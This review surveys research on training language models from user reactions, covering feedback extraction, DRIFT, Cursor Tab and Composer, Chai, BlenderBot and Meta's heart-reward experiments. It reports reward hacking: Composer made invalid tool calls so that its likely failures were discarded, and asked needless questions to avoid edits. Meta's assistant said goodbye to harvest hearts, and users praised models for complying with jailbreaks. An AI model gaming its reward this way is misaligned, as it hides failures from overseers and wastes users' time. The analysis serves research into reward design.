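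*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts the feedback in users' next messages into five kinds. One author read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 language models, and found 101 cases of feedback.

| Kind of message | Example | Cases | What a trainer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
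| Rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 | Pair the old answer with the next one, if the next one is better |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 | Treat the answer as incomplete, not as wrong |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 | Use the correction to write a better answer |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Use the answer as a bad example |
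| Praise | "Thank you!" | 9 | Use the answer as a good example |

The researchers removed conversations that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 left, 77 (35%) contained feedback. A second annotator relabelled part of the sample and agreed fairly well on which messages were feedback (Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Users rarely praise an answer, probably because a correction helps them get a better one and thanks don't. A missing "thank you" is therefore very weak evidence that an answer was bad, and a missing complaint is also weak evidence that it was good. In 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases of negative feedback. If each complaint was about one error, users let at least three quarters of the errors pass.

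Don-Yehiya and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, call these messages explicit feedback. Praise and complaints are deliberate judgements, but a user who rephrases a request is only trying to get a better answer, so the trainer has to infer what the user thought of the previous one.

### How often feedback occurs, and how well a model finds it

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They later dropped one of the LMSYS conversations. WildChat's users shared their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot.

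| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative. The shares are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback in all of the LMSYS conversations. The WildChat sample was random but small. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because its results for automatic detection are possible only if about 67% of messages contained feedback in one test and about 25% in another. The safest conclusion is that feedback is common in long conversations.

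Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because, they argue, the first plot did not fully satisfy the user. But the user may have been pleased with the plot and ready for the next step. A trainer who treats every follow-up request as a complaint will penalise answers that people wanted to build on.

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so both teams used a language model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, which flagged 134 cases in the hand-labelled conversations. Only 58 of these were right, so 57% of the flags were wrong, and the model missed 43 of the 101 real cases. The team then ran it on about 334,000 conversations and collected 173,859 examples, with about 15 negatives for each positive. If the error rate was the same there, only about 75,000 of the examples were real.

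Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a new prompt that included worked examples. On the fully labelled conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, but it found only 36% of all the messages that did. It did worse when it also had to classify the feedback as positive or negative. Only 26% of its positive labels and 30% of its negative labels were correct. Human annotators agreed substantially when using the same three labels of positive, negative and no feedback (a kappa of 0.74), so the messages are clear enough for people to label fairly consistently. GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

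### What people praise

Praise is rare, and it may not mark the best answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 user messages that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random from each dataset. In both datasets, an automatic toxicity score was slightly higher for the messages that led to praise than for the other two groups. When the researchers read some of the conversations, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request.

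They also scored the requests on seven criteria, such as whether a request was specific and whether it came from a real-world need. In LMSYS, requests that led to praise had the lowest average score (0.18, compared with 0.31 for random requests). Many were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse), and the users praised the model to encourage it to go further. Training on that praise would reward the model for complying with these requests.

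The pattern was partly reversed in WildChat, where requests that led to praise had the highest quality score by a small margin (0.33, compared with 0.31), mainly because far more of them called for creativity. LMSYS users came to test models, so they may have tried more jailbreaks than people doing everyday work. The team found all these messages with an automatic detector whose praise label was usually wrong, so the true differences could be larger or smaller.

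Refusals explain little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of responses in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### Training on complaints

Because praise looked unreliable, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints. They reasoned that a complaint shows where a model fails and often how to fix the answer. They took requests whose answers had drawn negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than most of the models in the logs, write two new answers to each. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the user's complaint. As a control, it also wrote new answers to randomly chosen requests.

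The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers, using 20,000 conversations in each setting. They also used KTO, which needs only single answers marked good or bad, to encourage praised answers and discourage those that drew complaints. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from real users in WildBench. Higher scores are better on both.

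| Training data and method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS, new answers to random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, new answers where users complained | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, new answers written with the complaint | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
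| WildChat, KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat, new answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, new answers where users complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, new answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini. Mistral gained at least 68 points on WildBench from new answers to random requests, without any user feedback. Compared with that control, answers written using the user's complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of four cases but lowered the WildBench score in all four. Choosing requests that had drawn complaints, without using the complaints, helped Vicuna but hurt Mistral on MT-Bench, and never helped on WildBench.

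Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Their method makes this likely because it pairs the corrected answer with the original request. If a user asks for a plot and then complains that the y-axis has no label, the training example shows a labeled axis as the answer to a request that never mentioned labels. Over thousands of such examples, the model learns to add things that nobody asked for.

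A separate test supports this explanation. A reward model compared the two kinds of GPT-4o-mini answers to the LMSYS requests. Given only the original request, it rated the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of cases. This rose to 48% when the model was also given the complaint. So the answers did respond to the complaint, but even with the complaint included, they were rated no better than answers written without it.

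### Two methods that report gains

Wang and colleagues report better results with their method, DRIFT, which also learns from complaints but doesn't need a stronger model. In each training pair, the rejected answer is a reply that dissatisfied a real user, and the preferred answer is a new reply to the same request, written by the model being trained. The prompt for the new reply usually includes the complaint and an instruction to improve. The researchers train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), then repeat the process with new replies from the updated model.

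The DRIFT researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on WildFeedback, the set of labelled ChatGPT conversations. Before the first round, they trained each model on 491 pairs in which a user went from dissatisfied to satisfied after a revision. The main rival method, SPIN, used replies that satisfied users as the preferred answers and the model's own replies as the rejected ones. They also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rather than users scored the answers.

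The table shows WildBench task scores and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark, after a correction for answer length.

| Training | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| The 491 pairs only | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| DRIFT, two rounds on all complaints | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 44.9% |
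| DRIFT, two rounds on UltraFeedback | 50.3 | 59.3 | 37.1% | 47.4% |
| SPIN, two rounds on satisfied replies | 37.9 | 44.0 | 29.0% | 30.9% |

DRIFT raised the WildBench score by about three points for both models. Its larger headline gains on AlpacaEval 2 are in win rates that aren't corrected for length. The 7B model gained nine points by that measure and three with the correction, and the 491 starting pairs account for most of those three points.

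DRIFT improved the 14B model's WildBench score by 4.2 points on UltraFeedback, compared with 3.2 on users' complaints, so it is doubtful that the complaints were responsible for the gain. Most of it may come from DRIFT's design, which moves a model away from fixed replies by other systems and towards its own latest ones. Fixed replies that nobody had complained about might work just as well. SPIN's scores fell on satisfied replies, but they fell further on UltraFeedback, so the decline doesn't prove that satisfaction is a bad signal.

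Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, took a different approach, which they first published in 2024. They asked how likely a user would be to thank the model for an answer, and had a language model estimate this without any real users. The team wrote a set $F^+$ of favourable replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and a set $F^-$ of unfavourable ones, such as "That makes no sense!". For a request $x$ and an answer $y$, the score is

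$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|F^+|}\sum_{f \in F^+} \log p(f \mid x,y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F^-|}\sum_{f \in F^-} \log p(f \mid x,y),$$

where $p(f \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the language model gives to reply $f$ as the user's next message. The researchers calculated this separately for understanding, engagingness and instruction-following, with ten replies of each type, and averaged the three scores.

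When Llama-3-8B-Instruct estimated the probabilities, the preferred answer scored higher in 66% of pairs, averaged over eight benchmarks. The best conventional reward model, trained on about a million labelled pairs, reached 76%. Accuracy fell to 55% when the score used only the favourable replies and to 58% when it used only the unfavourable ones. Zhang and colleagues then used the scores to train the same Llama model with DPO, and its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 33.2%. The win rate of a second model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. It rose to 34.3% when the training scores came from a version of Llama that the team had trained on written critiques, reworded by GPT-3.5 to sound like a user's reactions.

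The method shows that a language model can already predict fairly well which answers people would thank it for. It provides little evidence about the value of real reactions, which the researchers avoided because they are noisy and expensive to clean.

The three papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared complaints with random requests, while the other two teams mainly compared a trained model with its starting point or with other training methods. Liu's results would also look excellent by that standard, since training on LMSYS answers written with the complaint raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19 to 41. But using random requests instead raised it to 49.

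The models may matter too. In Liu's experiments, weak models learned from a much stronger one, which could easily have masked any contribution from users. DRIFT started with better models and had no stronger one to imitate, so complaints could have counted for more. When Wang and colleagues ran DRIFT without showing the model the complaint, the results were only slightly worse. Neither paper gives much reason to think that the wording of complaints helps on hard tasks. Testing whether it helps to know which answers users complained about would require running DRIFT with rejected answers that drew no complaints.

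### Thanks for a failed attempt

Those experiments trained on reactions once or for a few rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied a small model that trained on reactions every night. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted. A judge then chose which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those overnight. The study included 127 runs, which lasted from a few days to a year.

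When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's score on separate test tasks rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed close to that. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two. Showing it the user's words didn't prevent the decline. In the year-long runs, the model that used the user's words to judge itself peaked at about 52 on day 6 and ended the year at 5.

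Kongsilp therefore used a separate model, fixed during each run, to score users' reactions. The first version did fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly to each result, and four of its five runs scored 34 to 59 after two weeks. The second version faced simulated users who reacted more like people, and it scored their politeness as approval. In one case, the agent bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The scoring model gave this reaction its top score, so the failed attempt went into the training data. Three of five runs trained on one to three such attempts on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 the next day and never recovered. WebShop mostly teaches a model to complete purchases, so these attempts probably taught it to give up without buying.

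A later version of the reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It mistook only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by runs that used the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on its first night.

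The four good runs then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of the attempts they learned from had failed. These runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge knew the outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. Too little data might explain it, although earlier runs with even fewer examples had kept their gains for two weeks.

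Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those that learned from more failed attempts ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The relation is partly circular, since a model that has stopped buying produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because all the runs start from about the same level. Of 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the one that ended lower never trained on anything.

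A better reader can't help when users don't know whether they got what they asked for. In a second benchmark, $\tau^2$-bench, the agent served airline and retail customers who couldn't see the database containing their bookings and orders. Customers sincerely thanked it even after it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted as successful were failures. After a larger model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on these conversations for 30 days, its score on the airline tasks fell from 25% to 2%. When it was trained using the true outcomes instead, its score rose from 28% to 35%.

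The comparison is less clear across all the tasks, which include a telecom domain the agent never practised. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from reactions and to 13% when it learned from true outcomes, but with three runs of each kind, the difference could be chance. Most of the successes it learned from were airline tasks, which may have narrowed its skills.

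Kongsilp concludes that a trainer should trust a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. A person can tell whether a chatbot made a letter sound friendlier, but may not know that its summary of a contract left out a clause they never read. Such errors bias the feedback, so collecting more thanks doesn't remove them. The evidence comes from small models and simulated users, and Kongsilp designed the shopper, so the rate of polite give-ups is not an estimate for real people, though the rule doesn't depend on that rate.

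### Accepted and ignored code suggestions

Programmers can read suggested code before they accept it, which makes acceptance easier to trust than thanks from a customer who can't see the result. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts and suggests the user's next edit. The user presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion, or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab's model on these choices.

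Cursor's model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Often nobody could predict what the user will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. One solution is to filter the suggestions. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing product, had a filter that scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the model itself to stop making bad suggestions.

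Jain illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, a reward of $1-\tau$ for acceptance and $-\tau$ for rejection gives an expected reward of $p - \tau$, which is positive only when $p$ is above $\tau$. With $\tau$ set to 25%, a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so a model that maximises this reward shows the first and withholds the second.

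The penalty for rejection is essential because, if Cursor only rewarded acceptances, every suggestion with any chance of being accepted would be worth showing. If it rewarded only the acceptance rate, the model could do well by suggesting only closing brackets. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated than the example and also depends on other factors, such as the size of a suggestion.

Training uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

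$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is what the model does (including showing nothing), $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model does $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the reward. The formula makes rewarded actions more probable and penalised ones less probable. It holds only for actions that the current model chose, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

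The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes for the same amount of use, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, but had fewer unwanted ones to ignore. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for instance, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

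This reward requires a rule for when an ignored suggestion counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method that records a rejection if the user makes other edits or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A missing response is more informative here than a missing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because a user who types something else has usually passed over the suggestion. But the rule also records a rejection when someone reads slowly, answers the phone, or types the suggested code by hand. Long suggestions take longer to read, so a fixed time limit makes them more likely to be recorded as rejected.

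Accepting a suggestion shows only that the code looked right, or close enough to edit, when the user pressed the key. The user may delete it a minute later.

### A coding agent trained on live use

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, edits files and runs commands on its own, so Cursor can observe more than a keypress. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on billions of tokens from real sessions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, the company runs a set of tests to check that nothing has become worse.

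In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is a stricter test than accepting it, because the user has had time to find problems. The gains are small, and the post gives no margins of error.

The post also reports two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then carried no penalty. This kept its bad results out of the data, and the remaining examples were no longer typical. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

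The other case involved clarifying questions. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask a question whenever an edit was risky, and its editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. Tab similarly gets a reward of zero for showing nothing, but that is often the right choice for Tab because the user hasn't asked for anything. Someone who gives Composer a task has asked for an edit, and a question that only postpones it wastes their time. Penalising every question would also have been a mistake, because clarifying questions can lead to better work, as the planning panels did in Microsoft's writing experiment.

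Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide in live training than in a simulation, because real users want to get things done and object when they can't. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. The argument works for failures that users can see, such as a missing edit, which programmers notice within minutes. But they may keep an edit with a security hole for months, and it counts as a success until somebody finds the hole.

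## Models trained on engagement and reactions

Programmers who keep a bad edit usually discover the mistake eventually, but people who chat with an invented character for companionship have no comparable test of a reply's quality. The company that runs the chatbot has none either, and can record only whether users write back, what they write and whether they add a heart. Four published experiments have turned these signals into rewards. Two date from 2023 and used models far weaker than today's, so the size of their effects is now mostly of historical interest. They remain useful because each compared several signals on the same chatbot.

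### Choosing among four replies at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes work at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbots were built on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, which the team had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

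The training data was 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot reply. For each reply, the log recorded how many more messages the user sent and whether the user pressed the button for a different version. The researchers derived two labels from these records. The continuation label is 1 if the user sent at least $K$ more messages after the reply. In a conversation with five replies and $K = 2$, the first three replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. The retry label is 1 if the user did not press the button.

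Both labels depend on guesses about what users thought of the replies. The continuation label counts the last replies in a conversation as failures, even if the user stopped because it was bedtime. The retry label counts every reply that the user didn't retry as a success, whether or not the user liked it.

A small signal model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, learned to predict the label. For each user message, GPT-J produced four replies, and the app sent the one that the signal model scored highest. GPT-J's weights never changed. Picking the best of four can make a given reply at most four times as probable as before, which limits how far the chatbot's behaviour can move.

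In the main test, each new user got one of four versions of the chatbot for 30 days. One version had no signal model, and the other three each had a different one. The table shows each model's results relative to the version with no signal model.

| What the signal model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
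| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users were still active on day 30 without a signal model, about 13% would be with the best version.

The model that predicted both events had the highest retention, but it led the retry model by 5.6 points and each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the two may be equally good. The 12.6-point gap between the retry model and the continuation model is less likely to be due to chance. According to the paper's abstract, conversations up to 70% longer translate into more than 30% higher retention. In the retention test, however, the version with the 30% gain had conversations only 17% longer, and the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain, 12%.

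Irvine and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a retry is a complaint about one reply, while conversations end for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot's last reply. Another is that some replies keep people typing at the time without making them want to return later.

In the team's smaller tests, delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. Conversation length therefore depends on the rest of the product as well as on what the replies say. Training the signal model on ten times as much data added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, while making the model ten times larger added 5 points, which favours companies with many users.

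Chai also asks users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings are four stars. A signal model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points). One that predicted two stars or more lengthened conversations by 8.7%. Avoiding one-star replies seems to have helped more than selecting four-star ones.

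The experiment measured only engagement. Irvine and colleagues argue that being engaging is the whole purpose of a social chatbot, so they had no reason to check whether the longer conversations were better in any other way. The preprint is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results.

### Which replies made BlenderBot's users answer

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) examined how the selected replies differ from ordinary ones, which the Chai experiment had left out. They used public logs from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had put online, containing 3.1 million of its messages from August 2022 to January 2023.

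They wanted to reward long conversations directly, but their classifiers could not reliably predict how many more messages a user would send. The best was right less than 60% of the time, so the team dropped that signal. Their results on conversation length therefore rely on indirect measures, such as whether the user replied at all and how long the next message was. They also tried the sentiment and emotion of that message, measured with existing classifiers.

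For each signal, the team fitted a classifier that predicted from the conversation and BlenderBot's reply whether the user's next message would qualify. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies and the classifier picked one. Five crowdworkers compared each pick with BlenderBot's normal reply. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for traits such as being controversial or unfriendly, and the researchers found that its labels matched theirs more than 90% of the time.

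| Signal used to pick replies | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal BlenderBot) | n/a | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Next message has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Next message has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| At least 5 words and not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
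| At least 5 words and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| At least 5 words and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Picking replies that were likely to get any answer produced the most controversial messages, and workers liked them no better than the normal ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into writing again. Picking for joy cut the share of controversial replies in half. Requiring joy excludes angry answers, which a rule that rewards any answer would count as successes.

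Each percentage comes from 200 replies. At that sample size, the fall from 17% to 8.5% in controversial replies is unlikely to be chance, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and chance could explain any of the changes in unfriendliness. The 20-word rule complicates the paper's conclusion that rewarding longer conversations makes a chatbot more controversial, because that rule left the share of controversial replies at 17%. Workers also liked its picks most.

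Part of the gain over normal BlenderBot probably came from choosing among 20 candidates, whatever the criterion. As a control, the researchers picked the candidate to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, which requires no user data. Against this control, the 20-word rule's lead shrank from 12 points to 7.5, and the joy rule's from 9.5 to 4.

Pang and colleagues never sent the selected replies to users, so they couldn't measure whether controversial replies would have kept people talking. Chai's experiment measured users' behavior but not the content of the chatbot's replies.

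### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Neither of the 2023 teams changed the chatbot's weights. Han and colleagues, by contrast, trained Meta's general assistant, Meta AI, using a signal model for love reactions, which users add by holding a finger on a message and choosing a heart. The signal model, a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, learned from a million messages, including 100,000 with hearts.

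The team chose hearts partly because they seemed to correlate with retention. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. But ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate of 0.1%. If hearts did cause people to stay, and training raised the average to 0.128%, the odds of staying would rise by about 0.02% by the same formula. The result supports choosing hearts over thumbs-ups, but it gives hardly any reason to expect that training on hearts would keep more users.

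Their evidence that the model can predict hearts is much better. The model scored a message that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. The team also took ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and averaged the model's scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the heart rate when real users tried each version. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. Meta could use such a model to reject versions predicted to get fewer hearts before anyone outside the company used them.

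The correlation across versions can be high even when single messages are judged poorly, because the errors partly cancel over 10,000 prompts. The correlation also applies to versions that were not optimized to score well.

Another drawback of hearts as labels is that users don't choose between two replies to the same request. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters with a public set of paired comparisons. They kept one reply from each pair at random, marked it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not, and trained a reward model on these labels. Its accuracy on pairs was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on complete pairs. The test was easier than the real task, though, because every reply had a correct label, while most messages that users like never get a heart.

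For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In every version, a helpfulness reward model trained on expert annotators' choices between replies had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward model had a weight of 0.3. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that scored best, with the usual drift penalty. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live A/B test.

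| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate compared with the first version | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that even a million prompts give a fairly rough estimate. The first version would get about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the second about 1,100 and the third 1,280. Han and colleagues calculate a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7% for the second version's gain over the first, but their formula treats every prompt as independent. One user can send many prompts, so the true interval is probably wider and may include zero. The third version's 28% gain is large enough that a wider interval would still exclude zero.

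The paper reports that helpfulness drops by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. Those percentages mean little, because the pairwise loss ignores any constant added to every score. Adding five points to every score would shrink the 16% drop to about 4%. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the first and third versions means that an annotator would prefer the first version's reply about 56% of the time. Against the second version, the first would be preferred about 52% of the time. The drop in helpfulness is real but modest by this measure, which uses a model's estimate of expert annotators' preferences as a proxy for quality.

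Training mainly changed the chatbot's tone. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users already gave many. The signal model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal, and filtering the data hardly helped. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this, but both trained versions still had slightly more violations than the first version.

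### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Users often add a heart as they leave, so a pleasant conversation can lead to both the goodbye and the heart without the goodbye causing the heart.

The signal model can't capture this distinction. It estimates $P(\text{heart} \mid \text{bye})$, the chance of a heart in conversations where a goodbye happened to occur. A trainer needs $P(\text{heart} \mid \text{do}(\text{bye}))$, the chance of a heart if the chatbot is made to say goodbye at a given point. The two differ most when the user has no intention of leaving, and the training data contains few goodbyes at such moments because little prompted the old chatbot to write them.

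Training then favoured farewells wherever they scored well. In one of the paper's examples, a user greets the assistant, and the higher-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish, and the version with the 0.3 weight repeatedly says goodbye.

These farewells were the most visible fault, but they probably produced little of the gain. Even if the extra goodbyes earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would lift the overall heart rate by only about 2%. The warmer tone is a more likely source of the other 26 points. The milder version also used "bye" nearly three times as often as the version without hearts, although Han and colleagues list it as having no visible reward hacking. Both trained versions ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

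Rewarding BlenderBot for getting replies had the opposite effect, increasing its share of information-seeking messages from 32.5% to 47.5%. Questions encourage users to send another message, whereas they might respond to a warm goodbye with a heart. A company could make its chatbot ask more or fewer questions by changing which signal it rewards, without learning whether users needed the questions.

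### Engagement as the goal, annotators as the reward

Nie and colleagues say that CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for training its chat characters, aims to increase engagement. But the main reward comes from trained annotators, who read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. Meta trains a preference model on these choices and uses its scores to guide the reinforcement learning.

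Meta had practical reasons for this indirect approach. An A/B test measures the effect of a whole version, so it doesn't show how to change a particular reply. Behavioural signals are tied to single replies but are noisy, whereas the company can control which pairs annotators see and how they judge them.

Annotators are an imperfect guide to what users find engaging, and they often disagree. In one test, three annotators judged each pair. A model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair agreed with such single judgements 60.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 59.0% for a model not trained on these pairs. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%, which shows that noise in the single judgements had hidden most of the improvement.

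Preference models also go out of date. A model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 picked the annotators' favourite in 54.6% of the live-chat pairs in the late-December batch. Adding that batch to the training data raised the figure to 66.9%.

The approach still raised engagement. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both breadth and depth in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively. Pictures contributed to the gains along with better replies. Letting users ask for pictures increased breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, and later versions also added them without being asked.

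Training for engaging chat worsened performance on other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on MATH, a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model Meta uses as its baseline. On MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with 86.0%. Meta trained this version before the launch, so large-scale user behaviour can't explain the drop. The drop may not matter to people who want to talk to a fictional character, but it would matter to a company using the same training method for a general assistant.

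### Four biases in Meta's signal models

Nie and colleagues treat another message within ten minutes of a reply as a sign of engaging and satisfactory content. But this continuation signal counts a reply as a success even if the user's next message is a quick complaint, and as a failure if the user returns hours later to thank the character. The signal may also favour particular kinds of talk, since *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that messages expressing romantic interest predicted conversations continuing more than twice as long.

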